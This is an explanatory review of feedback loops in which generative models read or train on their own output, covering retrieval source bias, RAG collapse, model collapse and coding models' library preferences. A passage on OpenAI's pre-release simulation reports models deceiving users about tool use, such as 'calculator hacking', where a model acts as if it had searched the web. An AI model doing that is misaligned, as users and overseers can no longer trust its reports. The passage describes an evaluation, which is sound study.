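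Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "mixed" and did not correct for its errors. Russell and colleagues compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4 per cent of the articles that Pangram labelled human and 78.4 per cent of those it labelled generated. If Pangram was right, GPTZero raises few false alarms on news, though it may raise more on shop pages and product lists, where the writing is more formulaic. The 42.7 per cent figure is a reasonable rough estimate for commercial questions, but not for everything ChatGPT reads.

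### Why search may rank generated text higher

Source bias is a search or recommendation model's tendency to rank generated text above human-written text with the same meaning. It contributes to the feedback loop because a generated page that ranks higher than it should is more likely to be read by the next model.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace the bias to the training data of neural retrievers. These search models turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and score how well they match, much as matrix factorisation matches users and items. Many learn from a large collection of questions for which people have marked the passages that answer each one. The marked passages tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly rarer words. Generated text differs from human text in the same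 two ways, so a retriever that learns to score that style highly will score generated text highly too.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that held human passages alongside versions rewritten by a language model. They compared the shares of the top five places that went to human and generated text, giving more weight to higher places, so a gap of 0.1 means a split of 55 to 45 per cent. The five retrievers trained mainly on marked answers favoured generated text on every collection, by 0.01 to 0.34, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight showed no consistent preference as a group, but three favoured human text on at least 11 of the 14 collections, by as much as 0.64.

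In the more convincing test, three retrievers that had been trained without labelled answers were trained further on such data. Afterwards they favoured generated text in 38 of 42 combinations. For one of them, Contriever, the share of human-written text among the top results on one collection fell from 64 to 51 per cent. Because the starting model was the same, the extra training must have caused the change.

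The evidence on fluency and rare words is weaker. Across some 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, the correlation between a passage's predictability and its score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. Something else in the style of the marked answers may explain most of the bias. The bias comes from training, and Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing training passages with a better balance of styles and by removing the part of the retriever's embeddings that reflects the difference.

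Generated pages can also rank high because they were written to do so. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company Naver fetched ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. They had a small language model combine those pages into new articles, with instructions to write like a search marketing specialist, and added one article per round to each question's set of pages, for 20 rounds. At the end, generated articles made up 67 per cent of the available pages but about 80 per cent of the top ten results, whether a standard keyword formula or a language model did the ranking.

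The accuracy of the answers changed little, going from 68.2 to 67.7 per cent with the keyword formula and from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent with the language model. One reason is that 66.8 per cent of the generated articles contained the right answer, compared with 51.7 per cent of the originals. Yu and colleagues consider the result deceptively healthy, since a company that tracked only accuracy would not notice that its answers now depended on generated articles.

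In a second experiment, the generated pages did not draw on the originals and contained deliberate errors. They again made up 67 per cent of the pool, but they took only 19 per cent of the top places with the keyword formula and almost none with the language model. Being generated therefore does not in itself help a page rank higher. The articles in the first experiment probably ranked high because they combined ten good pages and repeated their distinctive words, and the blogger's article was written the same way.

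### Source bias in a recommender that retrains

An earlier experiment studied source bias in a recommender feedback loop. In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and others (2024) used language models to rewrite Amazon product descriptions, then tested whether four recommenders favored the human or the rewritten versions. Most favored the rewritten versions, but when the researchers asked colleagues which description they would rather buy from, the colleagues showed no clear preference for the rewritten ones.

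Zhou and colleagues then simulated ten rounds of clicking and retraining. In each round, users clicked on items in the recommender's list, the share of generated items among those clicks determined their share in users' histories, and the recommender was retrained on those histories. In the main runs, users looked only at the top of the list. After ten rounds, the generated descriptions had 3.3 to 4.6 times the ranking score of the human-written ones, depending on the recommender.

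The size of this effect depends on how strongly rank influences what users look at. In another run, a user was half as likely to look at the second item as at the first, and a tenth as likely to look at the tenth. The generated descriptions ended with scores 1.03 to 1.4 times those of the human ones. For two of the four recommenders, this advantage was smaller than in the paper's test without a loop, although the set-ups differ in some details. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a loop amplifies source bias when users take whatever is ranked at the top, but it is hard to see any amplification when they also look further down the list.

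One remedy in the paper is to have a language model rewrite every description, including those already generated, and penalise the recommender during training if it scores the two versions differently. Nobody has to know which texts are generated. The method kept the bias small throughout the loop, and accuracy improved in most cases.

### What happens when a model reads its own answers

The remaining link is how the model uses a page that search returns. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) describes an early simulation of this loop, in which a system adds its answers to the document collection after each round and then answers from the enlarged collection. Druck and Smith ran a much larger set of simulations with recent commercial models and measured how much answers to the same question differed.

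Each simulation starts with a question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for it. In every round, the model answers the question ten times from its current references. It then expands one or more of the answers into articles, under the instruction not to change the answer. The three designs differ in how the articles reach the model:

| Design | Change in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Other questions collapsed, start and end |
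|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every reference | 10 | 3% and 88% | 30% and 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original reference | 20 | 3% and 88% | 21% and 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and search picks the ten best passages from it | 30 | 2% and 77% | 32% and 75% |

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions and 57 others, such as how to improve one's personal branding. A comparison question counts as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same things. Any other question counts as collapsed if another model judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. These tests are strict, since a single extra name in one answer keeps a comparison question from counting as collapsed.

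Across all the experiments, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. Gemini collapsed least often, in 80 per cent of its comparison questions and 69 per cent of the others.

One of the questions asked for the best Twitch streamers (people who broadcast video games and chat live). At first, some streamers appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer was in all ten answers or in none. One who had been in half of the answers was now in all of them, while another who had appeared often was in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. Names that had been in every answer at the start still dropped out 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

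Part of the explanation is that the models don't reproduce the proportions in their references. The number of answers that mention a name stops rising once about five of the ten references mention it. A name in half the references can spread to most of the answers, and then to most of the next articles, while rare names disappear. This can happen even if the model doesn't prefer its own writing, and it may be enough to explain the collapse in Replace All.

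In Replace One, 23 per cent of comparison questions had collapsed after the model's first article replaced one original reference, compared with 29 per cent when articles had replaced all the references. To find out why a single article had so much influence, Druck and Smith looked at which references the model cited in that round. Self-authored references had a citation rate of 38.9 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for other generated pages and 7.4 per cent for human ones.

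Differences in quality did not fully account for the higher citation rate of self-authored articles. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and organisation. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, above all on answering the question directly. But among the 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the self-authored ones had a citation rate of 38.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the originals. In a regression that included all eight scores, being self-authored added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and being generated added nothing.

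Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own answers, as earlier research found when models judged text. They can't tell whether the content or the style attracts the citations. Another possible and more ordinary explanation is that the article expands an answer the same model gave to the same question from the same references, so it already contains most of what the model would say next time. It also covers the material of ten pages in one, which a score for thoroughness only partly measures. A careful human summary of the same ten pages might attract as many citations. Druck and Smith propose testing whether one model over-cites articles by another, which would help to separate these explanations.

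In the control, the researchers added no self-authored references, and the answers did not collapse. The paper reports this in two sentences, without figures or the number of questions. The result has some indirect support, because about 40 per cent of the original references in the Replace One comparison were already generated, yet only 3 per cent of the questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were introduced. Testing an assistant on a fixed set of stored pages in effect repeats this control, so the test would find normal variety however badly the feedback loop behaved after release.

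The simulations leave out the rest of the web, including new human-written reviews, newly released headphones, and articles by other companies' models. Druck and Smith left these out because a realistic mix would have required many more assumptions. As a result, the model's own articles dominate the pool by the last round of the Search design. On the real web, the share of pages about a given question that came from the same model's answer to that question is unknown, but it must be smaller than the total share of generated pages. Search is still the most realistic of the three designs, and it collapsed in about three quarters of cases even though the original pages competed for places throughout.

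The 79.6 per cent figure has two further limits. Most questions ran only once, because a simulation often cost 5 dollars or more, and most asked for comparisons. Answers that named more things at the start were less likely to collapse, so a different mix of questions would give a different rate. The paper also didn't measure whether collapsed answers were worse. When the evidence points one way, a question should get the same answer every time. The harm comes when chance produces a list of streamers that looks like a consensus.

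Druck and Smith say they have not proved that this is happening now, and that commercial systems may already filter out near-duplicates. They work for a search marketing company, which has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose their sources. They have published their raw data, which makes the result easier to check than most company research, but it would help if an independent group repeated the simulations with ordinary new pages arriving alongside the model's own.

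### Grok and its surname

At least one chatbot has picked up its own output from the public web. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X, and the phrase became a widely shared joke. When people then asked the new version, Grok 4, for its surname, some got the answer "Hitler". In a statement that month, xAI said the model had searched the internet because it has no surname, and the search picked up the meme. The company changed the model's instructions.

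This case has every step of the loop, from the first output through publication and search to a later answer. But the phrase spread mostly because people repeated it, and Grok largely found discussion of its posts. The loop also ran only once before xAI stepped in. The company could fix the problem quickly because a chatbot that names itself after Hitler attracts attention within hours. A less conspicuous change, such as an assistant no longer mentioning one of six good headphones, would draw no complaints.

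### Code in a shared project

Generated code can also reach later models without a public search engine. A coding assistant usually reads some of a project's files before it writes a new one, and the new file stays in the project for the next task. Suppose an assistant writes a function that tries a failed download three times before giving up. When another programmer later asks for an upload feature, the assistant finds that function and copies its approach, so the project now has two examples. By the tenth feature, trying three times looks like the team's convention, although nobody on the team chose it.

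There is much less evidence for code than for text. The experiments on source bias and RAG collapse used web passages, product descriptions and everyday questions, and Visokay and colleagues sampled web pages, not the private projects where most companies keep their code. A company's figure for how much of its new code AI writes would not fill this gap, because the loop depends on how much of that code the assistant later reads and whether it would have written something different if people had written the surrounding files.

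An experiment modelled on Replace One could test whether the loop also exists in code. Researchers could take a project that people wrote, replace one file at a time with an assistant's version that passes the same tests, and ask the assistant for the same new feature ten times after each replacement. The loop would exist if the ten solutions grew more alike as more files were replaced. Automatic tests, which articles about headphones lack, would probably stop a faulty function from spreading this way, but they would not stop a mediocre one that passes them.

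## Generated documents and code that models later train on

The blog article about headphones can also reach later models through their training data. Companies train language models partly on text and code collected from the web, where about a quarter of pages now contain generated text. This loop is slower than the one through search because nothing changes until a company trains another model. It is also harder to undo. An assistant stops reading a page when it drops out of the search index, but a model trained on the page keeps what it learned.

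A recommender retrains on how people responded to its recommendations, whereas generated documents and code become examples for later models to imitate, whether or not anyone has read them.

### When retraining amplifies a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when training on model-generated data makes a model's biases worse. They found that it depends mostly on whether the model's outputs look like a random sample of its training data.

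In their example, a program tags photos of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the photos in its training data are tagged "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A program built for accuracy tags every new photo "nurse", which is right two times in three. If these photos are added to an equal number of old ones, nurses make up 83 per cent of the next training set. A program that tags a random two thirds of the new photos "nurse" keeps the share at 67 per cent, but its tags are right only 56 per cent of the time.

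In the general version, people label m new examples in each round and the current model labels another k. The engineers then train a new model on everything collected so far. A function φ(x, y) measures the bias, for instance by giving 1 if the tag is "nurse" and 0 if not. A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if

|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ

where y is the label in the training data, f(x) is the trained model's label and E is the average. This must hold for any labelling of the same kind of inputs, not only the one that people produced. It doesn't require accuracy. The model may tag the wrong women as nurses, as long as it tags about the right number.

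If δ does not grow with the dataset, the model's bias never ends up further than δ(m + k)/m from the bias in the human data, however many rounds follow. This limit equals δ/(1 − g), where g = k/(m + k) is the generated share of the new data. To derive it, let B be the eventual distance between the model's bias and the bias in the human data. After many rounds the starting data hardly count, so a share g of the training data is off by B and the rest is not. The model adds at most δ to the error in its data, so B ≤ gB + δ, which gives B ≤ δ/(1 − g). The limit is 2δ when models label half of the new data and 10δ when they label nine tenths.

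The same applies to text. Suppose 10 per cent of human answers to a question take a minority view, and a model generates a fraction g of the answers in the next training set. If the model gives each view as often as people do, the minority view's share of that set stays at 10 per cent on average for any g. If the model always gives the most common answer, the minority view appears only in the human answers, and its share falls to (1 − g) × 10 per cent.

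Most real models probably fall between these two. Suppose a model gives the minority view a tenth less often than it appears in the training data. After the first round of training, it gives that view 9 per cent of the time instead of 10, a difference few tests would detect. If generated text makes up the same fraction g of every later training set, the minority share p of the training data settles where p = (1 − g) × 10% + g × 0.9p.

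| Model | Minority share, g = 0.5 | Minority share, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully | 10% | 10% |
| Gives the minority view a tenth less often than its data | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Always gives the commonest answer | 5% | 1% |

The model in the last row behaves like a recommender that shows only its top items. It never writes the minority view, so that view gets no more generated text, just as Item B got no more clicks once nobody saw it. But people can still write the minority view, so human writing partly serves the purpose that exploration serves in a recommender, though less so as g rises. The example also assumes that people keep writing as before. If they read the model's answers and drop the minority view themselves, the 10 per cent falls as well.

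### Experiments with images and text

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. The first used small images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The share of images that the model labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 per cent of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases, by 1.6 and 2.4 per cent respectively, so an engineer would have had good reason to keep retraining.

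In the second task, a model described photos of activities such as cooking, including whether the person was a woman. Among activities with a female skew, 70 per cent of the people in the data were women, but the first model predicted 90 per cent. With δ at 20 points, the theoretical limit is above 100 per cent, so it does not constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women in 95 or 97 per cent of cases, depending on the share of generated data. For activities with a male skew, its predictions became more male. Most of the distortion in the female-skewed activities came from the first round of training, which added 20 points before any feedback, while the loop added another 5 to 7.

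In the third task, the one closest to a chatbot, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, and its completions made up 80 per cent of the new training data in each round. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likeliest candidates, while beam search looks for the single most probable continuation. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text, of which human completions had 0.1 on average. The count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theorem's limit for that stage because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

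Feedback can make text less toxic. Taori and Hashimoto's classifier rated 23 per cent of the human completions as toxic but only 14.5 per cent of the first model's. Feedback then lowered the model figure to 11.5 per cent under beam search, further from the human data, but left it unchanged under nucleus sampling.

They also found that, with beam search, training the model for five times as many steps, until it came close to memorising its data, cut the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent and the model copied more text verbatim, with the memorisation rate rising from 11 to 25 per cent.

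These experiments use one model, a constant share of generated data, and fixed inputs. They also put every output into the training data, whereas people choose which answers to publish. That choice could add variety, if someone asks for ten slogans and posts the oddest, or reduce it, if they post the safest.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known result about this loop comes from an extreme case. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that they had fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. In what they called model collapse, rare content disappeared first, and errors built up from one generation to the next. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

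In the main version of that experiment, each model trained only on its predecessor's output, so g was 1 and the limit δ/(1 − g) was infinite. There was no human text to correct the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that human text stays on the web when new models appear. When they kept the earlier data and added each new batch of generated data to it, the error stayed bounded.

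Suppose a model learns only an average, such as people's mean height, from a batch of human data, and the error in its estimate has variance v. The model then generates a batch of the same size, centred on its estimate, and the next model learns from that batch. Each generated batch adds a new random error.

- If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full. The tenth model's error has variance 10v.
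- If the batches accumulate, the second is only half of the data, the third a third, and so on. The variance is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is 1.55v for the tenth model and never exceeds 1.64v.
- If people had supplied all ten batches, the variance would be 0.1v.

Accumulation prevents the collapse, but adding nine batches of generated data still left the model worse than one batch of human data did, and about fifteen times worse than ten human batches would have. Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even one generated example in a thousand can cause what they call strong model collapse, in which more data stop improving the model. Their claim is compatible with the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop falling without growing. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the forecasts of catastrophe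 rely on conditions that real training does not meet.

The critics seem to be right about runaway degradation, the claim that made the idea famous. Most web pages are still free of generated text, and older human text is still in the archives, so companies are far from the case in which g is 1. The milder version, in which rare content becomes even rarer, is harder to dismiss. Its size depends on g for the subject in question, which is probably much higher for recent subjects. A model can learn about the Middle Ages from pages written before 2022, but this year's events appear only in new pages, and models write a much larger share of those.

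### Popular languages and libraries

Programmers often import libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or running a web server. If models favour the libraries that appear most often in their training data, and developers accept their suggestions, software development could acquire its own form of popularity bias.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences that a feedback loop could start from. It gave eight models 525 Python tasks whose descriptions named none of the libraries in the reference solution. All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other libraries. NumPy, which handles numerical arrays, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. When asked to write the first code for a web server, the models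 used Flask (released in 2010) in 88 per cent of answers and FastAPI (released in 2018) in 9 per cent, although FastAPI was gaining followers much faster on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across the 525 tasks, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions, although each model had three attempts at every task. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity, but the models' overuse of NumPy is better evidence of one. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged imports that a task did not need, though the results were similar when the researchers varied that instruction.

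The preference for Python is stronger. The researchers chose five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast, and had each model start each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When the models were asked to rank languages for these projects, the language they used most came first in only 7 of the 40 cases.

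*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures models' success instead of their preferences. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer. Gu and colleagues had five models attempt 3,011 programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode in nine languages, and submitted each of the 135,495 answers once. The table shows the share that passed in six of the languages, in order of popularity.

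| Model | Python | C | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 68% | 77% | 71% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 59% | 50% | 52% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 47% | 56% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 38% | 39% | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37% | 22% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a programming language's popularity predicts success better than the model's ability. That holds for Erlang and Racket, the two rarest languages, but not for the rest. DeepSeek-V3 did far better in Rust than GPT-4o mini did in Python, and four of the five models did better in Go than in C, which is more popular. Most failures in the rare languages were programs that did not compile, which fits a lack of training examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 63 per cent of the puzzles in Python and none in Erlang. The Erlang result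 is so extreme that it may be partly due to how the researchers extracted or submitted the programs.

The researchers also had coding tools build 17 applications, such as a ticket-booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks (larger packages that set the structure of a program). They wrote no code themselves and only pasted error messages back. Established combinations such as Vue with Spring Boot usually worked within three attempts, while SolidJS with Actix, a newer pair, often needed more than five or never worked. Svelte with FastAPI also did badly, even though FastAPI has slightly more followers on GitHub than Django, which did well. A model's success may depend on how much older code it had to learn from rather than on a framework's current popularity.

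All five models in the puzzle test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed part of the gap. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest, scored only 9 points lower in Rust than in Python.

### From preference to adoption

So far this is a one-way effect, from training data to output. It becomes a loop only if developers follow the model's choice, the resulting code enters later training data, and the next model leans further in the same direction. Twist and colleagues describe such a loop as a risk, and Gu and colleagues call it an "open empirical question" whether AI adds to the advantages that popular languages already have.

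Neither study compares the models' choices with the shares in their training data, a comparison that Taori and Hashimoto's theory requires. If 88 per cent of the web servers in the training data used Flask, models that use it 88 per cent of the time would be sampling faithfully, and the loop would not amplify Flask's share. Twist and colleagues make an indirect comparison for Python. Models write 90 to 97 per cent of benchmark answers in Python, and the researchers reason that its share of an even sample of GitHub would be much lower. They suspect that companies favour Python when they select training data or fine-tune their models. If so, a company could reduce the preference by changing its selection, without waiting for developers to write more code in languages such as Rust.

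Evidence from real projects gives little support to the simple version of the loop. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that AI agents had proposed to established projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which the researchers contrast with the narrow choices in earlier tests. But only 1.3 per cent of the changes added a new dependency to a project. The agents probably used mostly what the projects had already installed, so the variety reflects earlier choices by people. Use was also concentrated at the top, with the testing tool pytest imported in 42 per cent of the Python changes that imported any external library.

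In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and compared the same developers at times when they used AI more and less. In the final version (2026), AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. According to Corvinus University, one of the institutions behind the study, AI use at the average American level is associated with 2.7 per cent more new combinations of libraries, mainly among experienced developers. The data end in 2024, before coding agents became common, and the researchers say that their design is not ideal for establishing causes.

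Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub around the month when each first used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 that month, from an average of 0.9, and stayed above its earlier level for months. About two thirds of the rise remained when they excluded every change that Claude had co-authored. Quispe and Xu present the result as an association, because someone who has already decided to write a Rust program may install the agent for that purpose. Quispe was a research associate at Microsoft–GitHub, and Xu works for GitHub, which sells its own coding assistant.

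Both studies find that individuals try more things, but that is not evidence against concentration across the group. In the four-user example from Spotify's researchers, each person's consumption became more varied while the group's became narrower. Developers who each add two languages could all be adding the same two. The first version of the study by Daniotti and colleagues reports more library combinations that were new to everyone. This points away from narrowing, but the most popular library's share could still have grown. In a smaller experiment, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers' solutions were more alike when a language model had helped. The researchers suggest narrowing across the whole profession only as a conjecture.

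Models' preferences also change faster than a self-reinforcing loop would suggest. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave three versions of Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. Some choices were nearly unanimous. In Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, the payment service Stripe appears in 64 of 70 answers about payments. Yet according to *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the database library Drizzle completely replaced its rival Prisma between one model version and the next. A loop that only strengthened existing favourites would not cause this change, so something in the newer training data or fine-tuning must have outweighed Prisma's head start.

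Newer models also write their own code more often instead of choosing a library. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that three Claude models with training data up to August 2025 built a custom solution in 11 to 14 per cent of answers, compared with about 21 per cent for two with data up to January 2026. Amplifying sells to makers of the kinds of tools it ranks, and they have a stake in the results. If the trend is real, counting libraries will miss a growing part of the loop, because a thousand projects could contain near-identical code for the same job without importing the same library.

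Download counts are also hard to interpret. In *Data deep dive #1*, the software company Probabl tried to find out whether coding agents explain why developers downloaded scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, two billion times in a year. It found no continuous data on how many people use the agents, so it used downloads of the AI companies' own Python packages as a proxy.

The switch from Prisma to Drizzle offers a better test. Claude Code normally labels the changes it co-authors, and Quispe and Xu found 7.8 million labelled changes on GitHub. Researchers could compare the database libraries in new projects with and without the label, before and after the switch. If Drizzle's share jumped only in the labelled projects, developers were following the model. To test the last step, researchers could apply Taori and Hashimoto's procedure to code. They would let a model write a fixed share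 of the programs in a training set, retrain the model on that set, and count the libraries in its answers after each round.

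## Which recommender lessons carry over to generative models

The experiment on database libraries would follow a common design in recommender research, in which a system's output joins its data and researchers count what changes after each round. Dean and colleagues use recommenders as their only detailed case study, but they expect some of the principles to also apply in newer fields, including language models that use external tools. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites recommenders, pricing algorithms and automated trading as evidence that a system can meet its objective and still make things worse once others react to it.

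How much a recommender can teach about a generative model depends on how alike the two are. Six properties matter most for feedback loops:

| Property | Recommender | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | The service can log each item it showed and to whom | The company can log its answers, but not where users publish them or who reads them there |
| Speed of the loop | Minutes to days through retraining, probably months through producers | One task to the next in a code project, days through search, months or more through training |
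| Choice of output | Mostly the top-ranked items | Usually a random draw that favours likelier words |
| After withdrawal | The rankings stop, but changed habits and new content remain | Published text and code remain, and other models can read them |
| Untouched control group | Possible for users, not for the shared catalogue | Possible for users, not for the web |
| Range of actions | Orders items that others made | Writes new text and code, and as an agent also edits files and uses other services |

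Recommenders are retrained faster, but generative models add new material faster. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) warned that these models return material to the web much faster than people can write it. Engineers therefore have less time to notice a problem than they do with a recommender, where people such as sports editors first have to adjust to a new ranking.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and recommends comparing the model with what the organisation did before. This is too strong for a recommender's effect on its users, since a company can keep some of them on an older version. The argument does hold for the effect of generative models on the web, because there is no separate web without generated text to use for comparison.

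### A fixed test set describes the world before release

A recommender's log contains no reactions to items the system never showed, and no evidence of how users and producers will respond to the next version. The second gap is as serious for generative models as it is for recommenders, but the first is less serious.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a test at OpenAI that closely resembles offline evaluation. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by grading real conversations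 in the same way. The grader can judge a reply that no user has seen, so the test avoids the problem of missing clicks that makes a recommender's log so hard to use.

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were fixed before anyone looked at the results, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model.

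The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations. They found that the errors came mostly from differences between the test system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

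Users' messages therefore changed too little between these releases to make the forecasts much less accurate. This is encouraging for a company that replaces one chatbot with a slightly better one, but Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show what would happen after a sudden jump in what models can do. Their test also grades one reply at a time, so it cannot detect a loop like RAG collapse, in which each answer looks fine and the harm comes from the answers becoming more alike.

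### Loops enlarge what a system over-selects

This lesson holds only for models that overproduce what is already common. Taori and Hashimoto showed that if a model samples in the same proportions as its data, those proportions stay roughly stable. The assistants in Druck and Smith's simulations did not sample this way, and coding agents probably do not either.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on building 36 programs in stages, 196 in all. One program is a source code search tool that must handle only Python at first, then also JavaScript and C++, and in the last stage also Go, Rust and Java. At each stage the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not the earlier conversation. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rework it twice.

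Two measures of code decay rose in most runs. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already very complex, rose in 77 per cent of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match known patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5 per cent. Duplication grew by 96 per cent over a run, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3 per cent. The agents seem to have added many copies of existing code but little new bad style.

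Erosion rose in only 53 per cent of 473 Python projects from GitHub. Per step, agents' code became verbose about seven times faster than the code in these projects and eroded five times faster. These ratios are hard to interpret because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a GitHub step is a single commit, which may fix one line in a mature one. The study also did not test agents that receive someone else's good code at each stage. Other benchmarks do supply clean code, which Orlanski and colleagues criticise because agents then don't have to deal with the consequences of their own decisions. Running the same problems both ways would show how much of the decay comes from agents building on their own work.

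The effect on real projects has been smaller so far. Among 321 projects with enough history before and after January 2024, 59 per cent were more eroded afterwards. The typical rise was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of what an agent adds in one stage, and some of the rise may be ordinary ageing.

The two settings overlap in recommenders built on language models. *EchoTrace* (2026) fed such systems their own recommendations as if users had followed every one. On MovieLens data, the recall of one system fell by up to 6.19 per cent over five periods. Keeping some real user choices in the data partly stabilised the loop, much as human text limits the drift in a language model's training data.

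### Deliberate exploration exposes the problem

Randomisation carries over well as a way of measuring. Asking an assistant the same question ten times is easy and shows how varied its answers are. A search company could copy Kuaishou's random insertions by hiding suspected generated pages from, say, a random 1 per cent of searches and comparing the answers. Druck and Smith's control, which kept the model's own articles out, was a small version of this. An ordinary A/B test would be less informative because of symbiosis bias, since two versions that read the same web also read each other's output.

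Exploration carries over less well as a way of correcting errors. When a recommender shows a neglected video, clicks soon show whether people like it. When a language model samples a random response, there is no such signal unless someone collects feedback. Companies ask for ratings, but *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that a lack of standards and guidance limits how far they use this feedback to adjust their models. An immediate rating also can't capture a problem that appears a year later.

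Exploration is also riskier when outputs last. A user can swipe past an unwanted video, but if a coding agent picks an unusual library to learn about it, the project may depend on that library for years. It is therefore safer to randomize what a model reads than what it writes into other people's work.

### Retraining settles at an acceptable point

This is the weakest of the five lessons, even for recommenders. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model, but their guarantee holds only if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Miller and colleagues showed that the stable model can be the worst one available. Neither result covers effects that outlast the model that caused them, such as text and code it generated that remain published.

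Companies also don't repeat the same training procedure, since they change the data and fine-tuning with each new model. Claude Code's sudden switch from Prisma to Drizzle suggests that such changes can outweigh several rounds of feedback. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that generative models will stabilize or that they will collapse.

Models from different companies also learn from one another's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes this as a network of models, each with its own real data and trained partly on text from the others. It says the long-term behaviour of such networks is poorly understood, and examines when the models stabilise and how much variety remains.

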